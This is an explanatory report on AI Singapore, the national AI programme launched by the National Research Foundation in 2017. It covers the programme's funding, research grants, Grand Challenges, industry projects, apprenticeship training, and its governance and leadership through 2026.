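# AI Singapore: its launch by the National Research Foundation in 2017, its programmes, leadership and funding

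## Why and how the National Research Foundation launched AI Singapore in 2017

AI Singapore (AISG) is Singapore's national artificial intelligence programme. It pays for AI research at the country's universities and research institutes, helps companies build AI systems, and trains engineers. The National Research Foundation (NRF), the government body that plans and funds research in Singapore, announced the programme in May 2017 and offered up to S$150 million for its first five years. AISG is not a government agency. According to its website, the NRF supports it, and the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Nanyang Technological University (NTU) host it.

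### The NRF and the five-year research plans

The National Research Foundation has been a department of the Prime Minister's Office since 1 January 2006. It writes national research policy and also funds programmes and researchers directly. The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council sits above it and advises the Cabinet on research strategy. The council's members include cabinet ministers, business executives and scientists from Singapore and abroad. According to the foundation, the council's chairman in 2025 was Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister when AI Singapore began.

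The NRF can promise money for several years because Parliament created a separate fund for it to manage. In *Second Reading Speech by Mr Raymond Lim, Second Minister for Finance* (2006), Lim argued that many research projects need multi-year commitments, and that a statutory fund would protect them from yearly budget pressures and from a break in funding when the government changed. The government expected to put S$5 billion into the fund over five years, starting with S$500 million. Lim also wanted private companies to invest alongside the state, because their investment would be some evidence that the research was worth funding. He conceded that it would be hard to choose good measures of what research achieves.

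The larger sums come from five-year plans that cover the whole government. The first, the National Technology Plan 1995, had a budget of S$2 billion, and every later plan has been bigger. The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) published the sixth, the *Research Innovation Enterprise 2020 Plan* (RIE2020), which was in force when AISG began and committed S$19 billion for 2016 to 2020. Lee told reporters in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council* (2016) that this was 18 per cent more than the previous plan and about one per cent of GDP.

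An RIE plan funds several government bodies, including the NRF. Under RIE2020, the education and health ministries, the Economic Development Board and the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), which runs the public research institutes, administered their own schemes. The planners divided most of the money in advance, a little over half of it among four technology fields and the rest among three programmes that served all of them: academic research, manpower, and innovation and enterprise. Health and biomedical sciences had S$4.0 billion and advanced manufacturing S$3.2 billion, while "services and digital economy", the field where AI fitted best, had only S$0.4 billion. The planners left another S$2.5 billion, called "White Space", unassigned so that the government could fund new needs during the five years. This allowed a minister to announce a national AI programme sixteen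 months into the plan, even though the plan had not listed one.

### The reasons the government gave

The National Research Foundation's launch press release, *AI.SG* (2017), linked the programme to two existing policies. One was Smart Nation, the government's effort to use digital technology in public services, transport, healthcare and daily life. The RIE2020 planners had already made Smart Nation the vision for their whole research plan, and had picked urban mobility, healthcare IT and productivity in services as the areas where digital research could help most. AISG later started with a similar list of sectors.

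The other was the work of the Committee on the Future Economy, which the government convened in January 2016 to rethink economic strategy. The committee delivered its report in February 2017, and the prime minister accepted all seven of its strategies the next day. The fourth was to "build strong digital capabilities", and the NRF presented its AI programme as a response to it.

The connection is looser than the NRF suggested. In its chapter on digital capabilities, the Committee on the Future Economy singled out data analytics and cybersecurity. It called for helping small firms adopt digital tools and for better use of government data, but did not mention artificial intelligence. The executive summary mentions AI when describing how robots and AI programs displace routine jobs. The committee therefore provided a general mandate, and the decision to use it for AI came from elsewhere in government.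 The minister for communications and information, Yaacob Ibrahim, had told Parliament in March 2017 that the state would invest more in AI and data science.

The NRF gave more specific reasons in an annex to the press release. It said that large datasets, faster computers and new learning algorithms had together made AI a disruptive technology, and that countries were competing for the people who could build it. Singapore could still find niches if it moved quickly, but to do so it needed more AI practitioners outside the universities and had to get research into industry faster. The NRF added that most Singapore companies could not afford their own AI programme or assemble the mix of specialists needed to run one.

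Only the last claim, about companies, explains why the state should pool researchers and engineers in a single national programme and send them to work on business problems. Scarce talent and good research prospects would justify larger grants to universities, which the NRF already knew how to give. However, the NRF gave no figures to support the claim about companies, such as how many AI engineers Singapore had or how many its companies lacked.

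### The announcement of 3 May 2017

Yaacob announced the programme on the morning of 3 May 2017, at the opening of Innovfest Unbound, a two-day technology festival at Marina Bay Sands. NUS's *Events (Archived)* gives the festival's attendance as over 9,000. The NRF had dated its press release 28 April and embargoed it until he had spoken.

In *Speech by Dr Yaacob Ibrahim, Minister for Communications and Information* (2017), Yaacob said the government's strategy for the digital economy was to invest in frontier technology, support promising companies and train technical staff. He listed the AI programme first under frontier technology. His only concrete example was that in about three years, doctors and nurses might train in simulated emergencies with virtual patients. The published text of the speech contains no budget, but IMDA's *AI analytics and fintech boost for Singapore digital economy*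 (2017) attributes the S$150 million figure to him. The NRF's release also includes the figure, so the amount is not in doubt.

In the same speech, Yaacob announced the Singapore Data Science Consortium, which the NRF set up with NUS, NTU, Singapore Management University (SMU) and A*STAR to help industry adopt data analytics. The consortium was separate from AISG, but the two were to work closely together, and Ho Teck Hua, an NUS professor, led both. The consortium was closer than AISG to what the Committee on the Future Economy had asked for.

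The programme was called AI.SG when it was announced. The name had changed by November 2017, when GovTech, the government's technology agency, published *AI Singapore* (2017), which uses the wording "AI Singapore (formerly AI.SG)". Sources differ slightly on the launch date. Liew (2024), *AI Singapore Becoming an AI First Nation*, a set of slides by AISG's director of AI innovation, gives May 2017, but *AI Singapore*, a 2020 article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives June. The speech and the release both show that the announcement was in May. Work may have begun in June, but the article gives no reason for its date.

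### The six partners

The NRF described the programme as a government-wide partnership of six bodies:

- The NRF itself, which provided the money.
- The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO), a new office under the prime minister that coordinated the Smart Nation policy.
- The Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts foreign investment. Under RIE2020 it also funded master's and doctoral students to work on joint projects with industry.
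- The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency for the digital industry. In 2017 it was helping small firms to adopt digital tools, assessing young technology companies so that customers and investors would trust them, and running training schemes for technology workers.
- SGInnovate, a government-owned company that helps scientists and founders build businesses out of research.
- Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), which ran IT for public healthcare. Its chief executive, Bruce Liang, was also chief information officer of the Ministry of Health.

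The NRF did not specify what each partner would contribute and listed only its own financial commitment in the release. The membership suggests that the government wanted companies and public services to use AI. Four of the six members dealt mainly with companies or with a public service that might use it, and none was a university or research institute. IHiS represented healthcare, but the group had no regulator for finance, which was also among the first sectors. The NRF did quote a bank, Standard Chartered, which hoped to use AI to serve older customers, and Raffles Medical Group, a private healthcare company.

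### Three objectives and a target of 100 projects

The first objective was to use AI to address major problems in society and industry. The NRF's examples were moving more traffic at peak hours and coping with the healthcare needs of an ageing population. Ho promised a series of competitions on problems of this size, called "Grand Challenges". These became the core of AISG's AI Technology division.

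The second was to invest in deep capabilities for the next wave of science, which became the AI Research division. The NRF mentioned "explainable" AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand, and systems that learn in a more human way. This work also included related fields such as computing architectures and cognitive science. Part of the support was to come through two existing NRF schemes, the NRF Fellowship for early-career researchers and the NRF Investigatorship for mid-career researchers. Each offered up to S$3 million over five years. The NRF did not say whether these awards would count towards the S$150 million.

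At its launch in May 2017, the programme was about AI capability and adoption. Explainability was the closest topic to AI safety in the launch documents. Neither Yaacob in his speech nor the NRF in its release discussed the harm AI systems might do or how to test them. AISG's deputy director, Koo Sengmeng, raised such matters at a conference that October. GovTech reported him as saying that regulators would have to work out how to treat AI-driven decisions in business and healthcare, and that sociologists and economists should take part in the research.

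The third objective was to broaden the use of AI in industry, and it was the only one with a numerical target. The NRF aimed to deliver "100 meaningful AI projects and proofs-of-concept" that would quickly solve real problems for users, starting with finance, healthcare and city management. 100 Experiments, a scheme in AISG's AI Innovation division for building AI systems with companies, takes its name from this target.

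The target had no deadline, and the NRF did not explain what would make a project meaningful. A proof of concept shows that a system can work, but not that a company will use it every day or earn more because of it. Lim had foreseen this difficulty in 2006. The NRF had said that it wanted higher productivity and new products, which are harder to count than projects.

The NRF also planned a "makerspace" to support all this work, where members would share open-source software, anonymised datasets and high-performance computers. It hoped to attract start-ups, corporate laboratories and individual enthusiasts through hackathons and networking events.

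### What "up to S$150 million" meant

The NRF committed to investing "up to $150 million over five years", an average of at most S$30 million a year, and did not publish a yearly schedule or a minimum. Press accounts often left out the words "up to". Asian Scientist's *Singapore Invests US$107 Million In Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2017), for example, reported that the programme would receive the full sum. The announcement alone does not show how much the NRF eventually paid out.

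AISG's funding ceiling was about 0.8 per cent of RIE2020's S$19 billion national research budget, but it was large for a single computing programme. NTU was opening its own data science and AI centre at about the same time, with S$8 million from the university over three years. RIE2020's large collaborative grants for medical research had a maximum of S$25 million over five years, a sixth of what AISG could receive.

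The NRF did not name a budget line at the launch, so it is less clear which part of RIE2020 paid for AISG. AISG was a key initiative of the services and digital economy domain, according to the speech in IMDA's *AI Singapore 1st Year Anniversary Event*. If all the money had come from that domain's original S$0.4 billion, AISG could have taken up to three eighths of it. The White Space reserve, which existed for needs of this kind, may have covered some or all of the cost. The NRF's five-year commitment from May 2017 also ran into 2022, well after RIE2020 ended, so the next plan would have to fund part of it.

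### NUS as host

In the release, the NRF did not name a host for the programme or describe a competition for the role. The main sign of NUS's involvement is that the NRF appointed Ho as executive chairman while he was NUS's deputy president for research and technology. Standard Chartered also referred to a "partnership with NRF and NUS" in its statement for the launch, and The Edge Malaysia reported that RIE2020 was launched at "the NRF office in NUS". The simplest explanation is that the programme was based at NUS because its chairman already worked there, though the NRF did not say so. By the end of 2019, AISG was based in NUS's i4.0 building, according to *Driving Singapore's excellence in AI* (NUS News, 2019).

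The NRF wanted the programme to bring together "all Singapore-based research institutions", not just NUS. SMU's *Deepening national AI capabilities* lists those that took part: NUS, NTU, SMU, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and A*STAR. The four universities were the ones the RIE2020 planners classed as research-intensive. Their researchers could compete for AISG's grants and work on its company projects regardless of where the programme had its offices.

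## What the three pillars paid for and what they produced

AISG called its three original divisions pillars. AI Research gave grants to scientists, AI Technology ran the Grand Challenges, and AI Innovation built AI systems with companies and trained engineers on the same projects. Most of the sums AISG announced for these schemes were upper limits.

### AI Research: grants for new methods

AISG's first call for research proposals closed on 9 April 2018. Shortly before the deadline, OpenGov Asia, a news site about government technology, reported that researchers at universities, research institutes and publicly funded medical institutions could apply, while people from start-ups and other companies could join only as collaborators. Projects could run for up to three years, with up to S$500,000 for a Level 1 project and up to S$1 million for a Level 2 project, which required a team from more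 than one institution.

The call covered machine learning, computer vision, language processing and the ways AI works with people. AI Singapore wanted new algorithms rather than solutions for a particular industry, and was especially interested in systems that learn from little data. Image recognition programs of the time needed thousands of pictures to learn to recognise a cat, while a three-year-old needs three or four. AI Singapore lists work on this problem, called one-shot learning, among its 2018 research awards.

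Two of the suggested topics, robustness and explainability, concerned safety or trust. A robust system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. The division's wider agenda also included how to use AI safely and securely, and how to design it to fit ethical, legal and societal principles. But OpenGov Asia listed no safety outcomes among the call's technical outcomes, which were learning from small datasets, shorter training, "sense-making" and creativity.

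Trust was more prominent two years later. In *Anchoring deep national capabilities in AI*, a set of AISG slides, Winkler (2020) named five research clusters, including "trustworthy and explainable AI" and "privacy-aware AI". His reasons were largely commercial: trustworthy systems would boost adoption and build on Singapore's "trust" brand.

Winkler also gave the division a measure of success, which was for Singapore to stay first in the world in AI research by field-weighted citation impact per capita. Field-weighted citation impact compares a paper's citations with the average for similar papers. The target is a weak test of AISG's grants because it covers all of Singapore's AI research, and because the word "maintain" in it implies that the country was already first.

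Some later awards were much larger. According to NUS's *External Grants*, AISG is giving one project S$4.2 million between April 2024 and March 2029. The researchers want to build an assistant for people who do several tasks at once, such as a tennis coach watching students on different courts. One of the project's four parts is an "explainable and trustworthy" framework for working with the AI, so only some of the money counts as trust research.

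### Grants for governance and safety

AISG also began to fund governance research separately, and AI Singapore's *AI Governance Research Grant Call Awardees* lists a first round from 2021. AI Singapore's *AI Governance Research Grant Call* (2023) offered up to S$300,000 for a single lead researcher and up to S$800,000 for a larger team, for up to three years. Its two themes were "Should we trust AI?", which covered fairness, accountability, safety and privacy, and "Will we trust AI?", which covered what makes people willing to use it. AISG was particularly interested in disinformation from generative AI, how to evaluate AI systems when people disagree about values, and whether tools such as ChatGPT would erode skills at school and work. It welcomed technical proposals but preferred interdisciplinary ones.

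The research and governance divisions then jointly ran the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (AI Singapore, 2025). It offered each project up to S$1.2 million over three years, with up to S$900,000 for technical researchers and up to S$300,000 for experts in the social sciences, humanities or arts. The four themes were discrimination, copyright, social resilience and "control of agents". Agents are AI systems that act with some independence, and the first sub-theme under their control was "alignment and safety".

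This is the closest any of these calls came to the problem of keeping capable AI systems under human control. But each proposal had to address only one of the four themes, and AISG reserved no money for the fourth. It planned to make the awards in November 2025 and start the projects in January 2026.

### AI Technology: the Grand Challenges

AISG had three criteria for a Grand Challenge. The problem had to inspire researchers and the public, a solution had to benefit many people, and there had to be a recognised way to measure success. The priority areas in 2018 were healthcare, urban solutions and financial technology. Possible challenges included a citywide traffic-light system and a digital financial adviser for older people.

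AISG started with healthcare, announcing the AI in Health Grand Challenge in June 2018 after defining the problem with the Ministry of Health. The question was how AI could help primary care teams stop or slow the progression and complications of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol "by 20% in 5 years". The ministry expected about 1.5 million residents to have these conditions by 2020.

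AISG and an international panel chose three of the eleven teams that applied, and each could receive up to S$5 million over two years (AI Singapore, *S$35M research funding to leverage AI to reduce risk of diabetes*, 2019). After an evaluation, one team would get up to S$20 million more over another three years. The total of S$35 million was nearly a quarter of AISG's original funding ceiling.

The three winning projects were:

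- JARVIS-DHL, by NUS and the public healthcare group SingHealth, to help doctors predict complications and choose treatments for each patient.
- Explainable AI as a Service for Community Healthcare, by NUS and the National University Health System, which included automated food logging and tools for doctors.
- An adaptive care system by NTU, SMU and the National Healthcare Group, which would assess patients regularly and use games to encourage healthier behaviour.

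The judging criteria were looser than the target. In another AISG presentation, Berger (2019) listed the outcome indicators as "relevant medical outcomes, surrogate endpoints, and/or service levels". A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood sugar, that stands in for the illness. Because of the "and/or", a team could succeed by improving a clinic's service without showing that anyone's disease had slowed. Berger's other criteria included accuracy, affordability and safety.

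After a year, the JARVIS-DHL team had a prototype that estimated a patient's risk of complications over five years and identified the factors behind it. AI Singapore's *Ask JARVIS* reported that the team had learned to balance cutting-edge research with practical use in clinics. JARVIS was probably the project that went on to the second stage, since AI Singapore (2023) showed no other project under the health challenge. But *About AI Grand Challenge*, from Synapxe, the national health technology agency formerly called IHiS, still describes three competing teams. The working prototype was progress, but it does not show whether patients did better, and none of these accounts gives a result against the 20 per cent target.

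Later challenges moved away from the 2018 priorities. The goal of one, on education, was to use AI to raise young children's oral proficiency in their mother tongue by 20 per cent after two years of learning at home. Two others, on robust AI and on discovering new materials, began in December 2022 in partnership with the defence ministry's Future Systems and Technology Directorate and DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation.

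The Robust AI challenge concerned attacks on self-driving vehicles in which someone alters a physical object, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, so that a vehicle's vision system misreads it. Teams had to design systems that could recover at least 80 per cent of their original accuracy after such an attack. According to AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges related to the increasing use* (2023), seven teams applied and three won, two from NTU and one from NUS. Each winner could receive up to S$4 million over three years, with up to S$5 million over two more years for teams selected to continue.

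The first stage was therefore worth up to S$12 million, far more than a project could receive from the governance calls. AISG's largest identifiable commitment to safety research focused on protecting systems from attackers, and both the armed forces and industry were expected to use the results.

### AI Innovation: one project from problem to product

100 Experiments (100E) was for companies with a problem that no product on the market could solve but that existing AI techniques probably could, with limited research. AISG matched each company with researchers. Under the 2018 terms, AISG paid up to S$250,000 and the company had to contribute the same value. GovTech's *Can't find local AI talent?* (2017) explains that the company could contribute by hiring engineers to work on the project as well as with cash. AISG's money went to the lead researcher, who had 9 to 18 months to deliver a "minimum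 viable product", the simplest version that people can use.

KroniKare, a Singapore start-up, used the scheme to develop a handheld scanner for chronic wounds. Nurses took about 30 minutes to assess each wound, their judgements varied with experience, and only about 2 per cent of Singapore's nurses were qualified wound specialists. The project was meant to help hospitals decide which patients needed attention first. The scanner the project team built photographs a wound, separates the different kinds of tissue in the image and reports on the wound's condition.

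The work took nine months, according to AI Singapore's *Automatic Assessment of Chronic Wounds in Diabetic and Elderly Patients*. Two hospitals adopted the scanner, and a third completed trials. The article on AISG in *Communications of the ACM* describes the scanner as the first AI-based diagnostic tool that Singapore registered as a Class B medical device. The time savings are less certain, because AISG's case study gives both a reduction of 50 to 70 per cent and a fall from 30 minutes to 30 seconds, which would be over 98 per cent. The hospitals' decision to use the scanner is better evidence that it worked.

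If AISG had paid the maximum for all 100 projects in its original target, the cost would have been S$25 million, a sixth of its first budget. That excludes the cost of its own engineers and of training apprentices. In 2020 AISG doubled the target to 200 projects, and it later changed the terms as well, as AI Singapore's *FAQs* and AI Singapore's *100 Experiments* show:

| Terms | AISG's maximum contribution | Project length | Who leads the work |
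|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | S$250,000 | 9 to 18 months | University or institute researchers |
| January 2024, research track | S$330,000 | 12 to 18 months | University or institute researchers |
| January 2024, industry track | S$180,000 | 7 months | AISG's engineers and apprentices |
| 2026 | S$150,000 | 6 months | AISG's engineers and apprentices |

On the seven-month track, the company matched the S$180,000 with at least S$126,000 of staff time and S$54,000 in cash. Overheads and tax raised the cash portion to S$75,816. The company owned the resulting intellectual property. AISG's team cleaned the company's data, trained a simple model, improved it through experiments and handed over the code with documentation.

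The larger change was in who received the grant. In 2018 it went to a university researcher, which suited the original aim of getting research into industry faster. On the industry track, AISG kept the money and did the engineering itself. This was quicker and cheaper and gave apprentices projects to work on, but it brought less university research into companies. AISG now also offers a three-month version that ends with a proof of concept.

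By December 2019, AISG had taken on 50 projects, and companies were using the systems from more than 10 of them in their normal work. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which has taken over the Smart Nation office's role in the partnership, reported in *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026) that AISG had delivered over 300 AI projects by July 2026.

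AISG therefore reached three times its original target. But the ministry did not say how many of the 300 systems companies still used, and a six-month project is a smaller achievement than an eighteen-month one. Laurence Liew, AISG's director of AI innovation, told Thian in *AI training needs to move from being product-centred to outcome-driven* that funders may expect many projects when that is not always necessary or practical. He instead judged 100E by whether companies would stop needing it because they could do the work faster and more cheaply themselves.

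### The AI Apprenticeship Programme

AISG designed the nine-month AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP) with IMDA to supply engineers for these projects. Apprentices spent three months on coursework and then six months on a real problem, often a 100E project. The company behind the project could later hire apprentices who already knew its system.

In 2018 the programme was open to people who had graduated in any subject within the past three years and could already program at an intermediate level. Apprentices received S$2,000 to S$3,500 a month, or S$18,000 to S$31,500 in total. AISG received 144 applications for the first batch, which had 13 apprentices.

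The programme later opened to people in mid-career. According to AI Singapore's *The AI Apprenticeship Programme*, applicants must be Singapore citizens competent in Python and machine learning, and those aged 40 and above get twelve months instead of nine. Applicants must also pass a technical assessment and an interview. The stipend has risen to S$4,000 a month, according to NUS's *Information Session 2*, and there is now a six-month version.

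Official counts of the engineers trained rose steadily:

- About 60 by October 2019.
- About 180 by November 2021, in MDDI's *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021).
- Over 400 by February 2026.
- Close to 500 by July 2026.

The last two figures are compatible, since "over 400" and "close to 500" could describe nearly the same number, and more apprentices may have finished between February and July. The July figure may also include people from other courses, because it refers to Singaporean AI engineers trained by AISG without mentioning AIAP.

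*Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) gives a higher figure of more than 600 graduates, citing an AISG web page from 2024. That is more than the ministry counted two years later. The 600 may include apprentices who had not finished, or graduates of related courses, but the paper does not explain the figure. The ministry's count is safer because it is more recent and refers specifically to AIAP.

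Far more people took AISG's shorter courses. By November 2021, over 5,000 working professionals had trained under AI for Industry, and more than 55,000 students and adults had learned the basics of AI. These numbers are a poor measure of the supply of engineers, since an introductory course cannot replace nine months of full-time work.

### Did the training meet its objectives?

In February 2026 the MP He Ting Ru asked the government whether the spending on AI training and research talent announced in 2022 had met its stated objectives, and on what basis it had judged this. The money had expanded AIAP and created a new NRF Fellowship for AI.

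MDDI (2026) answered mainly with employment figures. Over 85 per cent of AIAP graduates had taken AI engineering-related roles across the economy, and the remaining 15 per cent had joined AISG itself. The NRF had also awarded four fellowships, but the fellows were at an early stage of their research. The ministry did not restate the objectives or give a target for these results, so it did not directly answer He's question.

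Another MP, Kenneth Tiong, asked MDDI about AISG's claim that over 90 per cent of graduates found placements, and how many of them AISG had hired itself. A training programme can raise its placement rate by employing its own graduates. The 15 per cent who joined AISG do useful work on its projects, but their jobs are not evidence of demand from companies.

The other 85 per cent show that employers wanted the programme's graduates, and it would clearly have failed if they could not find AI jobs. But the placement rate reflects selection as well as training. AISG chose applicants who could already program and knew some machine learning, then tested and interviewed them. Many would probably have found similar work without the apprenticeship, particularly once demand for AI skills grew.

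To separate the two, the government would need a comparison group. It could, for example, follow applicants who narrowly failed the technical assessment and compare their jobs and pay a year or two later with those of apprentices who narrowly passed. The two groups would have started with similar skills, so a large difference between them would be good evidence that the training helped. The ministry offered no such comparison, so its figures cannot show how much the apprenticeship added.

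### Governance, products and talent development

By 2020, the "makerspace" planned in 2017 had become AISG's fourth pillar, offering small companies ready-made AI components, datasets and advice. AI Singapore (2026) lists six divisions: the original three pillars, plus governance, products and talent development.

The governance division funds research on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and runs a course on AI ethics. The products division has taken over the ready-made components and develops SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asian languages. Talent development covers general AI education, including student competitions and the National Olympiad in AI. AIAP remains in the innovation division, alongside the 100E projects its apprentices train on.

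## Who governs and leads AI Singapore

AISG has four levels of authority. Government bodies sponsor the programme, a Management Committee oversees it, an executive chairman leads it, and a director runs each division. AISG's grant contracts state some of the sponsors' powers, but the government has published much less about what the committee and chairman decide.

### The government sponsors

Of AI Singapore's sponsors, the two that fund it have the clearest powers. In its standard terms for research grants, AI Singapore (2020) named the NRF and IMDA as its funders. The NRF approved the programme on 19 April 2017, two weeks before the public announcement, and IMDA approved it on 1 October 2019. Under the grant terms, AISG approves each project but pays a university only after receiving the money from the funders. The funders can inspect a project's accounts and premises, and can demand money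 back if AISG ends a grant because of fraud, misconduct or a breach of ethics.

The wider group of sponsors has changed since the NRF listed six founding partners in 2017. In July 2026 MDDI named only itself, IMDA and the NRF as driving AISG. It left out the Economic Development Board, SGInnovate and the health technology agency, and did not explain why.

The change may be smaller than the ministry's list suggests. A September job advertisement from NUS, *AI Governance Manager for AI Singapore (AI Talent Development)* (2026), names five supporting bodies: the same three plus the Economic Development Board and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that helps local companies grow. The ministry may have left out partners with smaller roles. SGInnovate and the health agency are on neither list, even though healthcare was the subject of AISG's first and largest Grand Challenge.

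A newer body, the National AI Council, sits above the ministries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs it, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a progress report on the National AI Strategy. It is unclear whether AISG reports to the council.

### The Management Committee

In 2017 the National Research Foundation assigned a Management Committee to oversee AISG's operations. Its members were to be experts from the research institutions, government agencies and companies. Its co-chairmen were Tan Kok Yam, a deputy secretary in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, and Ho Teck Hua, AISG's executive chairman.

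Ho therefore led the programme and co-chaired the committee that oversaw it. Tan, the other co-chair, gave the government an equal role in leading the committee. The NRF did not name the other members or say whether the committee would set budgets, choose projects or appoint directors.

The committee may no longer be active. AISG gave it no task in the 2020 grant terms or the 2024 grant guidelines, and MDDI did not mention it when AISG changed chairmen in 2026. MDDI and the NRF announced the new chairman, so these sponsors probably make the appointment.

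### Who chooses the research projects

For a grant call that offered up to S$5 million per project, AI Singapore (2024) said that it would assess proposals together with the research division's scientific committee or an international advisory panel. The assessors were to consider the quality and novelty of the science, the feasibility of the plan, the team's record, the likely impact and the budget, and applicants could not appeal.

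The advisory panel also advises AISG on its targets, its programmes and gaps in its research. AI Singapore's *International Advisory Panel (IAP)* lists six members, including Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and William Dally of Nvidia. The list may be out of date, because it gives one member's employer as "MCI", MDDI's former name.

Applications for the S$5 million grants closed in March 2023, but AISG did not finish the selection until January 2024. It attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging an international panel of outside experts. This suggests that AISG took outside review seriously, but the guidelines do not specify whether it could overrule the experts.

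In 2023, a separate evaluation committee chose five Grand Challenges projects from 16 proposals on robust AI and new materials, according to AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges*. AI Singapore described its members only as coming from "various stakeholders in the AI ecosystem".

### What hosting means for contracts and staff

For legal purposes, AISG is part of NUS. In the 2020 grant terms, "AI Singapore" means NUS acting through the office of its deputy president for research and technology. NUS is the legal party to the research contracts AISG signs. If the winning researcher works at NUS, the university both gives and receives the grant.

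NUS also recruits AISG's staff, and its September 2026 job advertisement lists AISG as a department of the deputy president's office. The person hired will work with the SAF AI Centre, a unit of the Singapore Armed Forces, to help write rules for governing AI. AISG's governance work includes this practical help for the military as well as academic grants.

A separate company, AISG Limited, handles intellectual property. Universities keep the rights to what their researchers invent with AISG's money, but they must give the company a free and permanent licence to use and distribute it. If the company earns royalties from a university's invention, it keeps 5 per cent and passes on the rest.

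### Ho Teck Hua and the move to joint hosting

Ho was executive chairman for nine years, from AISG's launch until 30 June 2026. At the start he was also NUS's deputy president for research and technology, whose office administers AISG. NUS's *Management Board* now lists Liu Bin in that post.

In 2023 Ho became president of NTU and remained chairman of AISG, which NUS hosted. AISG still named NUS as its only host in January 2024, but by 2026 it described itself as hosted by both universities.

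AISG has not explained the change. Ho's move is an obvious possible reason, but NTU was also a major recipient of AISG's grants, with two of the three winning teams in the Robust AI challenge. NTU's role as a host is also unclear. NUS was still advertising AISG jobs as its own in September 2026, and the 2020 grant terms predate the new arrangement.

When MDDI announced Ho's departure, it credited him with expanding 100E, the apprenticeships and the AISG PhD Fellowship, and with championing SEA-LION. The fellowship was partly meant to train local researchers, and its record on that aim is mixed. In December 2023, Sintia Teddy-Ang, AISG's director of operations, presented the results of five intakes. They total 45 fellows, 31 of whom were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Foreign fellows may stay and work in Singapore, but the presentation did not include figures on that.

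### Laurence Liew and the case for real projects

Laurence Liew became director of AI innovation in June 2017, according to The Org's *Laurence Liew*, so he has been at AISG almost from the start. The Marketing Society's *Laurence Liew* credits him with designing 100E and the apprenticeship programme.

Laurence Liew came from industry, unlike most of AISG's leaders. According to the AbeBooks author biography *Laurence Liew*, he founded Scalable Systems, which linked computers together for large calculations. He later directed research and development at Platform Computing and ran the Asia-Pacific business of Revolution Analytics, a data analysis company. He has degrees in engineering and knowledge engineering from NUS.

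Liew told Thian that much of the AI training offered by large technology companies was "a means to get customers onto their platforms". He had met people who spent six months on such courses, took only multiple-choice tests, and then could not apply what they had learned. He thought this training risked teaching people to operate a product without understanding the fundamentals. AISG instead trained its apprentices on 100E projects.

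The argument is plausible, since an employer can learn more from a working system than from a test score. But Liew based it on conversations with learners, not on a comparison of the two kinds of training. AISG has also supported product-centred training. With Enterprise Singapore and Microsoft, it helped small companies pay up to half the cost of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for a year, and the deal included training from Microsoft. Liew would probably reply that these companies needed basic AI literacy, not engineers. He told Thian that Singapore had focused on PhDs while most citizens might have no idea how to use a language model.

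He also thought public funders moved too slowly for AI. He said new language models were appearing every other week, so funders could not wait six months after a funding cycle to measure results.

Liew is probably still in his post. Several undated biographies list it as his current job, and neither AISG nor MDDI has announced a successor. However, the latest dated evidence is his own slides from 2024.

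### The other directors

Teddy-Ang's presentation named the rest of the leadership as of December 2023:

- Mohan Kankanhalli, deputy executive chairman. He has held the post since July 2022 and has also directed NUS's AI institute since March 2024, according to NUS's *Mohan Kankanhalli*. His research interests include trustworthy AI.
- Luke Ong, chief scientist. NTU's *Speakers* also lists him as an NTU vice president and dean of its computing college.
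- Bryan Low, director of AI research.
- Ng See Kiong, director of AI technology.
- Simon Chesterman, senior director of AI governance, who is a law professor and vice provost at NUS.
- Leslie Teo, senior director of AI products.

Teo, like Liew, came from outside the universities. AI Singapore's *Dr Leslie Teo* describes his career in economics and finance, including as chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. In 2019 he moved into data science at Grab, the ride-hailing company. The Business Times' *Leslie Teo* identifies him as a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

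The two directors from industry and finance ran the divisions that build things for companies, while academics ran research, technology and governance. This division suits the work, but AISG therefore needs someone above the directors to connect the two sides.

### Christian Wolfrum's appointment

Christian Wolfrum took over as executive chairman on 1 July 2026. He is NTU's deputy president and provost, its senior academic officer. He was previously vice president for research at ETH Zurich, where he was closely involved in setting up the Swiss National AI Institute and the Swiss AI Initiative.

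Wolfrum's main stated priority is connecting research with industry. He wants AISG to help produce "AI champions", meaning companies that build AI into the core of their products and operations and whose staff can build with it. He called research without industry impact "incomplete" and industry without deep research "short-sighted". MDDI also expects him to strengthen AISG's role in the National AI Research and Development Plan.

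The NRF had a similar aim in 2017, when it said the programme would help turn laboratory work into commercial products. Since then, AISG's own engineers have taken over much of the 100E work that university researchers used to lead. If Wolfrum wants companies to benefit from deep research, he may have to bring more academics back into these projects, which would probably make them slower and more expensive. He set no targets and did not say how he would do this.

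Wolfrum's view of AISG's future also differs in emphasis from Liew's. Liew, who hopes companies will stop needing 100E, told Thian that AISG would have failed if it still existed "in its current form" in five years. Wolfrum called AISG "the engine" that would close the gap between research and industry. Both could be right if AISG leaves routine projects to companies and focuses on harder ones.

Wolfrum did not discuss AI safety in his published statement. MDDI came closest when it described Singapore's ambition to be a hub for "trusted and impactful AI".

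### Rules on conflicts of interest

Most of AISG's senior leaders have worked at universities that can receive its funding. Ho held senior posts at NUS and then NTU, Wolfrum and Ong are at NTU, and Kankanhalli and Chesterman are at NUS. Each of these universities could submit up to five proposals in the call for S$5 million grants. Their doctoral students can also apply for AISG's fellowships under AI Singapore's *AISG PhD Fellowship Programme Application Guidelines* (2026).

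This overlap is hard to avoid in a country with so few research universities. AISG needs leaders who understand AI research, and many such people work at the institutions it funds. The overlap means AISG needs clear rules about who steps aside from a decision, but it is not evidence that anyone acted improperly.

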